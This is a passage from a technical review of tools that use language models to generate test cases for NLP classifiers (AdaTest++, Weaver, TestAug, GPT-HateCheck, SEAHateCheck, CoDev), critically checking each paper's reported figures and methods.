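The participants saved about 1.67 tests a minute. The researchers reported 0.83 failures a minute, apparently by halving that figure, but the averages in the table give 0.79. They also reported that GPT-3 wrote 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment classifier and 64% for the bot (63% according to the table). The prompt templates produced 37% of the failing tests in both tasks. AdaTest's original suggestions produced more failures than the templates for the sentiment classifier, where participants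 had topics and tests to build on, and fewer for the bot, where they had almost nothing. This would fit if requests are most useful at the beginning, but with three people per task it could easily be chance.

In two examples from the session records, participants came up with the type of test and GPT-3 wrote the sentences. One participant noticed that the sentiment classifier "would read negativity into the explanation" of a socially stigmatised situation, and so asked GPT-3 for sentences that explain a situation and mention a person's criminal history. This produced eight failures, and the participant then tried the same idea on religion. Another participant asked for recent news about female priests, hoping that a news style would make the sentences neutral, and found two failures.

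People testing the bot began with whatever was on their minds. One had a children's maths textbook nearby and wrote arithmetic questions, and another asked for the best restaurant in Seattle. Later, more of the ideas came from GPT-3's suggestions. While looking for a different problem, one participant saw the bot repeat a question as its answer and created a topic for this failure. The six participants created 27 topics. The paper's abstract gives the number as 26, probably because two topics overlap.

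The study shows that practitioners can learn to use AdaTest++ in 20 minutes and find failures with it, including in topics they chose. It cannot show that they would have found fewer with plain AdaTest, because nobody in the study used plain AdaTest. The researchers compare their result with the 0.6 to 2 failures a minute in the AdaTest experiments, and rightly point out that those testers had an easier task. But the people and most of the target models were also different. Ribeiro and Lundberg also removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting, whereas the newer figures include every failing test that a participant saved. Nor does the share of failures from the templates show how much the templates helped, since participants might have found the same failures without them. The researchers call for further experiments to measure the benefit of each addition.

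The numbers of passing and failing tests do not give a failure rate either. Two participants who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it got right. Another participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences about them. Without that comparison, a negative label could be due to the word "Mormon" or to the bias in the sentence, and if it is due to the bias, it might be correct. The researchers consider this confirmation bias a significant problem, and AdaTest++ has no feature to counter it.

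### Tests without a clear right answer

Participants marked 13% of their saved tests for the bot as "Not sure", but only 3% of those for the sentiment classifier. Under their instructions, the bot failed if its answer was very likely to be false, and it could say "I don't know" or "It depends" when a question had no clear answer. These rules don't make clear how to mark an opinion. Participants were unsure about the bot's answer that the Alps are the most popular place for a skiing holiday, and about a comparison of iPhones and Android phones in which it first declined to choose and then leaned towards the iPhone. Yet they marked a similar answer, "The best band is probably Radiohead", as a failure.

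One participant told the bot to suppose that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is right in ordinary arithmetic, but the pattern in the false premises leads to 36. The instructions did not cover whether the bot should correct a false premise or go along with it, so the participant would have to decide.

The sentiment task had the same problem. Participants were unsure whether the classifier should have labelled "She is an illegal immigrant." as negative, but they counted the same label for "He was born into a poor family." as a failure. Both sentences state a fact without expressing an attitude, so neither is negative if sentiment means the writer's attitude. But the sentence about poverty may well be negative if sentiment means how pleasant the described situation is. Some of the failures in the table are therefore failures under only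 one reading of the task.

A "Not sure" folder collects cases for which the developers have not yet specified the right output. They can settle these cases, write down the rule, and apply it to the tests that testers had confidently labelled. Doing this before fine-tuning a model on any of the tests keeps the model from learning from contradictory labels. But the folder contains only cases that made a tester hesitate, so it won't reveal a disagreement between two testers who are each certain of a different answer.

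### How Weaver suggests subjects

AdaTest++ helps testers express and follow up their ideas, but most of the ideas still have to come from them. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, took a different approach, borrowed from software engineering, where developers try to establish what a program must do before they write tests for it. In their tool, Weaver, the generator builds a knowledge base, which is a network of concepts connected by relations such as "type of" or "caused by". The tester uses it as follows:

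1. The tester enters a seed concept that describes the task, such as "online toxicity".
2. Weaver asks the generator a set of standard questions about the seed, such as what types of it exist, what motivates it, what its consequences are and who opposes it. The questions come from 25 relations in ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. For "online toxicity", the relation "done via" leads to "spreading misinformation".
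3. Weaver asks the questions again about the answers. After about 30 seconds, this gives two layers with around 500 concepts.
4. Weaver displays ten of them as branches of a tree.
5. The tester can open a concept to see more specific ones, request more suggestions at any point, or add, edit and delete concepts. Opening a concept makes Weaver ask new questions about it, which takes about eight seconds.
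6. The tester selects the concepts worth testing, and a built-in version of AdaTest suggests tests for them.

Words become ambiguous out of context, so for concepts below the first layer, Weaver's prompt to the generator includes how each concept relates to the one above it. The generator was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

Step 4 has to reduce about 500 concepts to a number that a person can take in. If Weaver showed only the concepts most relevant to the seed, they might be variations on a single idea. If it showed only the most varied ones, some would have little to do with the task. Weaver therefore looks for the set *S* of ten concepts with the highest value of

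(sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs in *S*) + α × (sum of *r*(*i*) over all concepts in *S*).

Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance in meaning between concepts *i* and *j*, which Weaver calculates with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The relevance *r*(*i*) depends on the probability GPT-2 assigns to a sentence stating that concept *i* often occurs in the context of the seed. The constant α sets how much relevance counts relative to variety.

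There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten concepts out of 500, far too many to compare. Weaver instead starts with all the concepts, removes the one that adds least to the total, and repeats until ten are left.

Suppose Weaver has to reduce three concepts to two for the seed "climate change", with α = 1. "Rising sea level" and "sea surface temperature increase" each have a relevance of 0.5 and are 0.2 apart. "Waste management" has a relevance of 0.4 and is 0.8 from the first and 0.7 from the second. Sea level contributes 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.5, sea temperature 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4, and waste management 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.9. Weaver removes sea temperature, which contributes the least, and keeps waste management, the least relevant concept, because it differs most from the others.

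### How much the knowledge base covers

Yang and colleagues tested whether the generator leaves out important subjects by comparing its knowledge bases with concepts that people had identified for four tasks. Two of the tasks, detecting hateful memes and detecting pedestrians, involve images. The other two, on feminism and climate change, are stance detection, in which a model decides whether a text is in favour of something, against it or neither. The knowledge bases contained 91% of the people's concepts on average, from 87% for feminism to 93% for memes. The researchers also checked 50 generated relations for each task and judged 81% valid.

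The 91% figure has three limitations. It applies to the whole knowledge base of about 500 concepts, but the tester initially sees only ten. The researchers also decided by hand whether differently worded concepts matched, and two of them agreed only moderately well when they labelled the same sample (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Finally, Weaver is mainly meant to cover concepts that people overlook, and a list of concepts that people thought of can't be used to measure how well it does that.

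The knowledge base often lacked two kinds of concept. Some were very specific, such as old photos in memes, though it usually had the broader concept (photos), which the tester could open. Others were combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. The knowledge base usually had both parts, but the tester had to combine them. Missing combinations could matter in practice, since a classifier may handle two subjects well separately but fail when they occur in the same sentence.

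### More concepts but no more failures

Unlike the AdaTest++ study, Weaver's main experiment had a control condition. Twenty graduate students, most with more than three years of machine learning experience, tested the two stance detectors, using Weaver for one and a version of AdaTest for the other. This version had the same interface, but participants had to come up with concepts themselves. Yang and colleagues varied which tool and which task came first. In each session, participants tested one model for 25 minutes and then spent five minutes choosing further concepts worth testing.

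The target model was ChatGPT, prompted with a short instruction. Yang and colleagues had looked for small fine-tuned classifiers for these tasks, but the available ones failed on simple tests. The experiment is therefore about what people choose to test, and provides no direct evidence about how small classifiers fail.

With Weaver, participants identified 57.6% more concepts. To measure variety, the researchers grouped all the participants' concepts by similar meaning, which gave 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change. Participants covered 47.7% more clusters with Weaver, and both increases were statistically significant. Without Weaver, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered.

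Some of this gain comes from the way the study measured it. Participants using Weaver could select a concept already on the screen, whereas the others had to think of one and type it in. The study also clustered concepts by Sentence-BERT distance, which Weaver itself uses to choose concepts that are far apart, so a participant who simply accepted its first ten suggestions would probably have reached many clusters. Nobody independently rated whether the extra concepts were worth testing.

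Participants found about 11 failing tests per session, or 0.44 a minute, with or without Weaver. According to the paper's abstract, participants using the tool "found more than 200 failing test cases" between them. Twenty participants with about 11 failures each make about 220, so this figure matches the Weaver sessions alone. The sessions without Weaver must have produced about as many. Participants also decided for themselves which tests had failed. Yang and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes struggled to tell whether an output was wrong, but did not question the participants' labels.

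Yang and colleagues expect that Weaver would help testers find more failures in longer sessions, because people without it would run out of concepts. This is plausible, since participants without Weaver were already returning to familiar concepts, but the experiment did not test it. A wider choice of concepts might not help much, because Weaver selects them for relevance and variety, regardless of how the target model performs on them. Testers will therefore spend some of their time on subjects the model handles well. They would still learn that the model passes tests on those subjects, which a count of failures does not show.

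Weaver also changed which subjects people considered. When testing the feminism detector, participants who used Weaver paid far more attention to violence than those who didn't, but hardly looked at science and engineering, which the others thought of on their own. Yang and colleagues suspect that Weaver's suggestions anchored its users.

In two case studies, developers used Weaver on LLM-based products for about three hours each, with the researchers' help. One developer, who was building a tool that turns transcripts into instructions, found that the instructions always followed the order of the transcript, even when the speaker had gone back and the steps needed rearranging. The other was building a tool to explain code, and at first got only generic suggestions from Weaver. The suggestions improved when the developer changed the seed from reasons why people want code summaries to the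 difficulties novices have with data visualisation code. Choosing that seed made the developer state the product's goal explicitly for the first time. The case studies show how much Weaver's suggestions depend on the seed, which the tester has to supply. With only two projects, and researchers helping on both, they don't show how developers would do alone.

### Who names the test types

In AdaTest++, the tester names most of the topics to test. GPT-3 can suggest others when asked, and its test suggestions sometimes reveal an unexpected failure that becomes a new topic. In Weaver, the generator proposes concepts and the tester selects from them. Testers therefore have to think of fewer concepts themselves, but the generator has more influence over what they consider.

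AdaTest++ relies mainly on the tester to make up for the generator's gaps by asking for whatever the suggestions lack. This works only if the tester notices what is missing. The prompt templates help a little because they pass on the habits of experienced testers, but the tester still has to fill in the subject.

Weaver's fixed set of questions makes the generator list the opponents, motives and consequences of a subject, including ones it might not have mentioned if asked generally for ideas. But the answers still come from a single model, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may know too little about specialised, very recent or confidential topics. For such tasks, they suggest building the knowledge base from documents or from the contributions of many people. The choice of generator also matters. With Llama 2 13B, a smaller open model, the knowledge base for climate change contained 83%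 of the people's concepts, compared with 91% for text-davinci-003.

The two tools are also good at finding different kinds of weaknesses. Weaver's standard questions are about the world, so a seed like "climate change" leads to subjects that people write about, such as rising sea levels. None of the questions is about wording, so they are unlikely to lead to negated praise or to sentences that begin with good news and end with bad. The AdaTest++ experts found such patterns by looking at a failure and guessing its cause. To get Weaver to suggest them, a tester would have to write a seed or an additional relation about language, and would already need to suspect that wording was the problem.

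## TestAug and GPT-HateCheck: writing new examples for a fixed list of test types

The CheckList suites already define test types for sentiment and duplicate questions, and a similar suite does so for hate speech. Most instances in these suites come from templates, so they are repetitive. TestAug (2022) and GPT-HateCheck (2024) keep the existing test types and use a language model to write more varied instances. They also try to automate the validity check, which AdaTest, AdaTest++ and Weaver leave to the tester.

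### How TestAug prompts GPT-3

*TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) extended existing test suites for sentiment classification, duplicate question detection and natural language inference (NLI). (This is a different Yang from the one who led the work on Weaver.) In NLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Some animals are brown" follows from "Some cows are brown".

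For sentiment and duplicate questions, the prompt consists of a one-line description of the test type and three random instances from the existing suite. For negated praise, the description is "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", and one instance is "No one enjoys that pilot." GPT-3 continued the list with "No one appreciates that air traffic controller." For NLI, the prompt is just a request for a pair of sentences with the same relationship as the examples.

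Each example is enclosed in curly brackets. Without them, GPT-3 tended to write long sentences unlike the examples and was less likely to produce properly formed pairs for the two tasks that need them.

The air traffic controller example barely departs from the template, but some outputs differ more. One prompt contained pairs such as "Who do students think is the top woman in the world?" and "Who is the top woman in the world according to students?" GPT-3 added a pair about what data show about popular baby names. The original template varies only the people, the superlative and the profession, so it could not have produced this pair.

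### A validity filter trained on human labels

An output from GPT-3 is invalid if half of a pair is missing, the expected label is wrong, or the sentence belongs to another test type. Two of the researchers labelled 30 to 50 outputs per test type as valid or invalid. If at least 90% were valid (80% for NLI), they used GPT-3's output for that type without a filter. Otherwise, they kept generating and labelling until they had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid examples, then fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell them apart. They tested this filter on the first batch of labelled outputs.

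The share of valid outputs varied widely between types:

| Test type | Valid before filtering | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: negated praise | 91% | no filter |
| Sentiment: negated praise with neutral words in the middle | 65% | 92% |
| Duplicate questions: an adjective replaced by a synonym | 89% | 89% |
| Duplicate questions: "more" with a word, "less" with its opposite | 51% | 92% |
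| Duplicate questions: active and passive swapped | 47% | 93% |

The researchers kept seven NLI capabilities, for which between 83% and 98% of outputs were valid, and left out others that fell below 80%. They report that the filters for the other two tasks all exceeded 90% accuracy, but three of the fifteen filters in their table fall slightly short, the lowest at 87.1%.

Even an accurate filter can leave enough invalid tests to distort the results. For one test type, about pronouns that refer to someone's family, half of GPT-3's pairs were valid, and the filter's accuracy and F1 were both 94%, so about 6 of every 100 pairs it keeps are invalid. Suppose these six have the wrong expected label and the target model answers 95% of all pairs correctly. The model will fail about five of the 94 valid pairs, but will also appear to fail five or six of the invalid ones, because its correct answers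 don't match the wrong labels. Roughly half of the reported failures would then be false.

The filter also needs far more human labeling than the paper's headline figure suggests. Fifteen test types needed a filter, and if the researchers collected 100 valid and 100 invalid examples for each, as the separate results suggest, they needed at least 3,000 labels. The real number was probably higher, because they had to keep labeling GPT-3's outputs until they had enough of the rarer kind. When 88.5% of outputs are valid, finding 100 invalid ones takes about 870 labels. At the reported rates, all fifteen types would take about 6,800.

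Yang and colleagues nevertheless claim to save at least 98% of the manual effort. They calculated this by dividing the number of new sentiment templates (1,441) by the total number of new and original templates (1,470), which leaves out the work of labelling. Labelling a sentence is quicker than writing a template, and a trained filter can screen any number of further outputs. But a tester who adds a new test type may have to start labelling again.

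### What TestAug's sentences add

TestAug also turns GPT-3's sentences into templates. If a word that filled a slot in one of the examples reappears in one of these sentences, TestAug makes it a slot again. "No one appreciates that air traffic controller" becomes a template in which any verb from CheckList's list can replace "appreciates". This can go wrong when the word is part of a fixed phrase. From "That customer service was not fun", TestAug made a template in which any noun from the air travel list can replace "service", so the template will produce "That customer pilot was not fun".

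The researchers obtained 3,275 new sentences from 292 sentiment sentences, and 6,427 new question pairs from 124 original pairs. They measured variety with self-BLEU, which is high when sentences share many word sequences. Self-BLEU fell from 0.85 to 0.63 for sentiment and from 0.78 to 0.63 for duplicate questions, but only from 0.45 to 0.43 for NLI.

More varied sentences don't necessarily reveal more failures. The researchers did not compare raw failure rates, arguing that a suite with a lower rate may still contain more failures. Instead, they set aside a common test set drawn from both suites, fine-tuned one copy of the target model on the rest of the original suite and another on the rest of TestAug's, and measured how often each copy failed the common tests. These are five of the ten models:

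| Failure rate on the common tests, % | Before | Original suite | TestAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 33.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 14.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 36.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| NLI, DistilBERT | 34.7 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| NLI, RoBERTa-Large | 17.8 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

TestAug's average was lower for all ten models, though some differences are well within the variation between the five random splits. The paper concludes that TestAug can find more bugs, but the experiment measures how useful each suite is as training data. The common test set includes sentences written by GPT-3, and only one copy of the model had trained on such sentences, so that copy was very likely to do better.

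The experiment suggests that the part of TestAug worth keeping is GPT-3's own sentences, which supplied the variety, and that multiplying them by filling slots in templates added little. Removing the expanded templates improved the results for four of the seven models tested this way. Removing GPT-3's own sentences raised the failure rate on duplicate questions from about 1% or less to about 6%, close to the result for BERT with the original suite.

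TestAug left out hate speech because GPT-3 returned a warning when asked for profanity. Two years later, however, the generator for GPT-HateCheck wrote hate speech.

### HateCheck's list

GPT-HateCheck takes its test types from *HateCheck*, a hand-written test suite by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). They define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. To choose what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to condemn it, so such quotes became a test type.

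The researchers kept 29 of 59 candidate types, 18 hateful and 11 non-hateful. The non-hateful types use much of the same vocabulary as the hateful ones, so that they catch classifiers that react to single words. The researchers dropped types that depend on context outside the message and types without an agreed label, such as humour.

They wrote 3,901 messages, mostly from templates, and five trained annotators judged each one. At least four of the five agreed with the expected label for 99.4% of the messages. The researchers removed the rest, along with all messages made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

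Two BERT models fine-tuned on hate speech data failed most of the tests in which a message rejects hate. On messages saying, for example, that nobody in a group deserves to die, they were right 12.8% and 12.0% of the time, and Perspective, the commercial model from the AdaTest experiments, was right 3.8% of the time. On messages that quote hate to condemn it, the BERT models scored 26.6% and 32.9%, and Perspective scored 15.6%. But Perspective scored above 95% on 11 of the 18 types of hateful message, so testing it only on hateful messages would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

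### Checking validity by inference

In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) point out that HateCheck's templates contain the same accusations whichever group fills the slot, while real hate speech relies on stereotypes about particular groups. They used GPT-3.5 to write new messages for 24 of HateCheck's 29 test types, leaving out the five about spelling.

GPT-HateCheck started with HateCheck's definition of each test type and added detail to the prompt only when the results were poor. It first reworded the instruction, then added an example from HateCheck, and for types that involve slurs it supplied a list of them. For hate that refers back to a group named earlier in the sentence, the final prompt specifies two clauses with the hate in the second. A general instruction describes GPT-3.5 as a crowd worker composing messages for research.

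To filter the output, Jin and colleagues used an existing NLI model that needed no further training. The model receives the message as its first sentence and a claim about the message as its second, and judges whether the claim follows. Negated hate takes two steps:

1. The filter checks whether "That text contains a negation" follows from the message.
2. It deletes the negation words, then checks whether the claim that the text contains hate speech against the group follows from what remains.

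The message has to pass both checks. A message that only praises women fails the first because it contains no negation. When the hate is supposed to be in a second sentence, the filter deletes the first sentence and checks the rest.

This avoids the thousands of training labels that TestAug needs, but someone has to write suitable claims for every test type, and some of the claims are too weak. For example, one type covers harmless words that look or sound like slurs, but none of its checks tests for such a word, so "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" passed without one.

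Another test type covers abuse of groups that are not protected, such as members of a profession, and its expected label is non-hateful. The first message of this type calls for violence against heterosexual people. Groups based on sexual orientation are protected under HateCheck's definition, so the expected label is wrong. The filter cannot catch this error because it checks only whether the message is hateful and whether it concerns one of seven listed groups.

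The filter reduced 5,874 messages to 4,731. Human judges then rated 951 unfiltered messages, which were all those about trans people and all those about no protected group. They did not rate the messages about the other six groups.

| Share judged correct | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Expected label (crowd workers) | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Test type (crowd workers) | 76.8% | 78.6% |
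| Test type (one expert) | 83.3% | 88.6% |

The crowd workers' agreement about test types was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.05), so the single expert's judgements are more useful. The percentages also don't show how many suitable messages the filter removed. It kept 744 of the 951 messages. By the expert's count, 792 fitted their type before filtering and 659 afterwards, so the filter removed about 74 messages that didn't fit and 133 that did. Losing suitable messages may be acceptable when new ones are easy to generate, but the filter caught fewer than half of the misfits.

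### Weaknesses that HateCheck's templates missed

Jin and colleagues ran HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained for abusive language, on both suites. Its accuracy was lower on the new messages for 13 of the 24 test types, lower on HateCheck for 8, and about the same for 3. The largest gaps, of up to about 30 percentage points, were for hate phrased as a question, hate expressed by negating something positive, and hate that refers back to an earlier clause.

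HateBERT also did worse on GPT-3.5's messages than on HateCheck's templates for three test types: strong negative emotion, very negative descriptions and dehumanisation. It had mostly scored above 90% on the templates for these types. Many of the GPT-3.5 messages it missed contain no slurs or profanity. Some present a stereotype about women or Black people as though it were a reasonable opinion.

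These failures matter for moderation, but some are in the wrong category. One missed message is categorized as an explicit expression of strong negative emotion, but it asks in a fairly mild tone why women bother with education. It would fit better under implicit derogation, another HateCheck category. A developer who trusted the category might collect more angry messages for retraining, even though the classifier's problem is with calm ones.

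HateBERT did worse on the new messages than on HateCheck's for 10 of the 13 hateful types, but for only 3 of the 11 non-hateful types. It gave GPT-3.5's messages lower hate scores, averaging 0.77 on hateful ones compared with 0.91 on HateCheck's, and 0.36 on non-hateful ones compared with 0.63. A classifier that predicts "hateful" less often will miss more hate and raise fewer false alarms, even if it can separate hateful from non-hateful messages equally well in both suites. This HateBERT model had also been trained on data labelled for offensive language, which is not the same as hate.

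Fine-tuning HateBERT on ToxiGen, a large dataset of implicit hate speech, did not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues found that this version labelled most of the messages non-hateful. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the original.

Jin and colleagues also describe the new messages as more natural, because GPT-2 predicts them more easily than it predicts HateCheck's. This is weak evidence, since one language model is likely to predict another's writing well. Real posts, with their slang and misspellings, might well score worse than either suite.

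### Translation and other languages

Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, used ChatGPT to write sentences that each contain one item to check, such as a number or a unit, and to list acceptable translations of that item. A translation passes if it contains one of them. The test sometimes failed correct translations of units, large numbers and currencies because the lists were incomplete, but these errors became negligible after people corrected the lists. Idioms have too many possible translations to list, so the paper used a similarity measure to compare each translation with a correct version and an overly literal one, but 59 of 100 German translations and 50 of 100 Spanish translations that passed were wrong.

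Versions of HateCheck in other languages originally relied on people. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and native speakers wrote its 36,582 messages by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *SGHateCheck* (2024) adapted HateCheck's list of test types to Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil with help from local experts.

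*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators corrected machine translations of HateCheck's templates. The researchers then gave the resulting messages as examples to SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, which wrote 19,802 more. They also tried Ministral, another open model, but it refused more often.

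Three native speakers rated each of 400 generated messages, about 2% of the total. They judged 72% to be high quality, with results by language ranging from 61% in Tagalog to 80% in Vietnamese. The share of template messages judged high quality is 83% in the paper's text but 89% in its table.

The messages matched their intended test types less well. The average score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 for Indonesian, 0.61 for Tagalog, 0.65 for Vietnamese and 0.70 for Thai. According to the paper, a message had to match its test type to count as high quality, but the researchers can't have applied that rule to get 72% for Indonesian if the average match was only 0.47. The generated messages may still help to measure a classifier's overall accuracy, but they are a poor basis for saying which type of hate it misses.

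Ng and colleagues tested LLMs rather than small encoders. Without fine-tuning, the LLMs scored lowest on messages that quote or mention hate to condemn it. HateCheck's interviewees had described this problem more than five years earlier.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list is more practical than AdaTest's growing tree of topics for comparing models or checking a new version of the same one, provided the labels are right. TestAug and GPT-HateCheck generate sentences without using the target model's output, so the test suite isn't skewed towards one model's errors.

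But more varied sentences can reveal new failures only within the types on the list, or close to them. HateCheck has no type for humour or for messages that combine slurs with profanity, so GPT-HateCheck has no prompts for them. SEAHateCheck has no type for messages that mix two languages, although Ng and colleagues say people in Southeast Asia often mix languages to evade moderation. The generator wrote about each country's protected groups, including people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, only because local experts had proposed them when the suite was adapted.

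The validity filter makes this limit stricter. In AdaTest, a tester who finds an unexpected failure can create a new topic for it. TestAug and GPT-HateCheck discard a sentence that doesn't fit its type, even if the target model gets it wrong in an interesting way. Testers could recover some of these cases by reading the rejected sentences on which the target model's output looks wrong, but they would have to judge each one themselves because its expected label is no longer reliable.

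## CoDev and Targeted Data Generation: writing examples for subgroups where the classifier is weak

CoDev and Targeted Data Generation (TDG), both from 2023, direct the generator towards the weak spots of one particular classifier, whereas TestAug and GPT-HateCheck generate the same sentences whichever classifier a developer tests. CoDev starts from a behaviour that a tester wants the classifier to learn, and trains a second model to pick out the sentences that most need a person's label. TDG instead looks for weak subgroups in the validation data, so the tester doesn't need to start with a behaviour in mind. Both methods use GPT-3 as the generator, and Khani and Ribeiro worked on both.

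### A concept and its two models

CoDev works with concepts, which Khani and Ribeiro define as sets of inputs together with the right behaviour for them. In Weaver, a concept was just a subject. One of their concepts for sentiment analysis is that religion does not imply a sentiment, so "I'm Muslim" is neutral. Another, for NLI, covers statements that stay true when part of them becomes more specific. If all cats like tuna, then all small cats like tuna. But "some cats like tuna" does not imply "some small cats like tuna", because the cats that like tuna might all be large.

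CoDev assumes only that the tester can supply a few examples of a concept, recognise whether a new sentence belongs to it, and label that sentence correctly. The tester doesn't have to describe the concept's boundaries.

CoDev then uses two models. The local model trains only on examples of the concept. The global model is the target model, and it trains on its original data plus the examples of every concept so far. A few examples can be enough to make the local model useful, because it only has to be accurate within a small region, where a simple rule often works.

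Neither model is reliable on its own, but when they give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 sentences for a concept with two possible labels. Each model gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. The models will disagree on about 18 sentences, nine where the global model is wrong and nine where the local model is wrong. The tester who labels those 18 finds nine of the global model's ten errors and corrects the local model nine times. If the tester labelled 18 sentences at random instead, they would find about two of the global model's errors.

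The tenth error stays hidden because both models make it. In practice, more errors would stay hidden, since both models learn from the same examples of the concept and are likely to share some mistakes. CoDev therefore also selects some sentences on which the models agree, though less often as the local model improves.

The local model also helps keep invalid tests from rising to the top of the list, which is a problem in AdaTest. Suppose GPT-3 generates "I didn't expect to like it, but I loved it" for a topic on negated praise, and the classifier correctly labels it positive. A local model that has learned to label such sentences would also label it positive, so the sentence would drop down the list.

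### How the tester and the models take turns

A tester teaches the classifier one concept as follows:

1. The tester provides a few labelled examples, and the local model trains on them.
2. CoDev puts some examples of the concept into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes more. The probability of choosing an example *x* is proportional to |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|, the difference between the global model's output *f*(*x*) and the local model's output *g*(*x*).
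3. CoDev selects some of the new sentences by the same rule. The tester rejects any that don't belong to the concept and labels the rest.
4. After several repetitions of steps 2 and 3, CoDev fine-tunes both models on the enlarged data.
5. The process ends when a round adds no new examples.

GPT-3 writes more varied sentences when the prompt contains fewer examples, but more of them fall outside the concept and the tester has to reject them. Some variety is essential because GPT-3 reaches new parts of a concept gradually, by building on sentences it has already written. CoDev will miss failures in any part of the concept that GPT-3 can't reach this way.

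Step 5 provides a more definite stopping point than AdaTest, whose users stopped when failures became hard to find. However, a round without disagreements could also mean that GPT-3 is no longer generating varied examples or that both models have learned the same shortcut.

CoDev keeps the local models after a concept is finished. When a tester adds another concept, CoDev compares the updated global model with each of the old local models and requests labels only where new disagreements appear, much as software developers rerun old tests after changing a program. AdaTest's debugging loop has no such check on earlier repairs. To protect the original task, CoDev also compares the updated classifier with the unmodified one and retrains on the original examples where they differ most.

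All of this assumes that every sentence has one right label. If two testers want different labels for the same sentence, CoDev can reveal the conflict but cannot resolve it.

### How combining data can break a concept

Khani and Ribeiro use a small linear model to show why a global model can fail on a concept that a local model handles correctly. The model multiplies each of an input's three features by a weight and adds the results. If several sets of weights fit the training data, the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

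In every input that belongs to the concept, the first two features are equal. The local model is trained on one example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 2. It learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The zero weight on the third feature is correct for this concept.

The original training data also contain one example, (0, 1, 1), with an output of 2. Trained on both examples, the global model learns the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). These fit both examples exactly, but the third feature now affects the output, so for the input (0, 0, 1) the global model predicts 2/3, while the local model predicts 0.

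The tester confirms that the right answer is 0. Adding this third example changes the global model's weights to (0, 2, 0). These weights differ from the local model's, but the two models now agree on every input in the concept because the first two features are always equal there.

Khani and Ribeiro prove an upper limit on how many such corrections are needed once the local model has learned the concept. The limit is roughly the number of independent ways inputs can vary that the original data affect but the concept's examples don't cover. In the example above, that number is one. The proof applies to linear models and noise-free data, so it can't be used to predict how many labels a text classifier will need. But it shows how two correct datasets can together cause an error that neither would cause alone.

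### Does CoDev find more than AdaTest?

Khani and Ribeiro renamed the method CoAlign in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, the NeurIPS conference version of their paper. That version gives more detail on the six Quora test types that AdaTest had repaired. Before any repair, the RoBERTa-Large classifier had 0% accuracy on two of the types and at most 61% on the other four.

After AdaTest's repairs, CoDev found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the classifier had learned too broad a rule. It had been taught that becoming "a positive person" means the same as becoming "a person who is not negative", and it also treated becoming "a mysterious person" and "someone with no mystery" as the same. In other cases the rule was too narrow, and the classifier failed to match "a blind person" with "someone who has lost his (physical) vision".

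These are real gaps in AdaTest's repairs, but they don't show that CoDev is more efficient. CoDev started with all the data AdaTest's users had collected, so the additional failures came from additional work, and AdaTest's users weren't given the same extra time.

In the comparison of how one repair damages another, each of the 50 disagreements should count as either damage or an improvement, because a pair of questions is either duplicate or not. But for the first pair of repairs, the counts include only 26 of AdaTest's disagreements and 12 of CoDev's. Khani and Ribeiro excluded invalid, irrelevant and unclear examples, which presumably accounts for the rest.

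Of the usable examples, 92% got worse with AdaTest's data (24 of 26) and 58% with CoDev's (7 of 12). For the other pair of repairs, the shares were 50% (18 of 36) and 31% (9 of 29). CoDev still does better in both cases, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw counts of 24 and 7.

### Starting with misleading examples

The tester's first examples may be unrepresentative, so Khani and Ribeiro tested CoDev on an extreme case. The concept consisted of Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". They gave CoDev five positive reviews about batteries and five negative ones about skin. A classifier could label all ten correctly just by checking which phrase each contained.

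The target model was a BERT classifier trained on reviews that contain the word "install". CoDev added ten examples in each of five rounds. A RoBERTa-Large model with 98.6% accuracy on Amazon reviews stood in for the tester. For comparison, Khani and Ribeiro trained the same classifier on an equal number of reviews drawn at random from the biased set.

| Accuracy, % | Biased reviews | All battery and skin reviews |
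|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| More biased reviews | 98.6 | 80.7 |
| CoDev | 94.9 | 94.5 |

The classifier trained on more biased reviews did very well on reviews with the same bias but slightly worse than before on the full set. With CoDev, accuracy was nearly the same on both. A plausible reason is that the target model already recognised many complaints about batteries as negative, while the local model had learned that battery reviews are positive. The two models would then disagree about these complaints, and labelling them would correct the local model.

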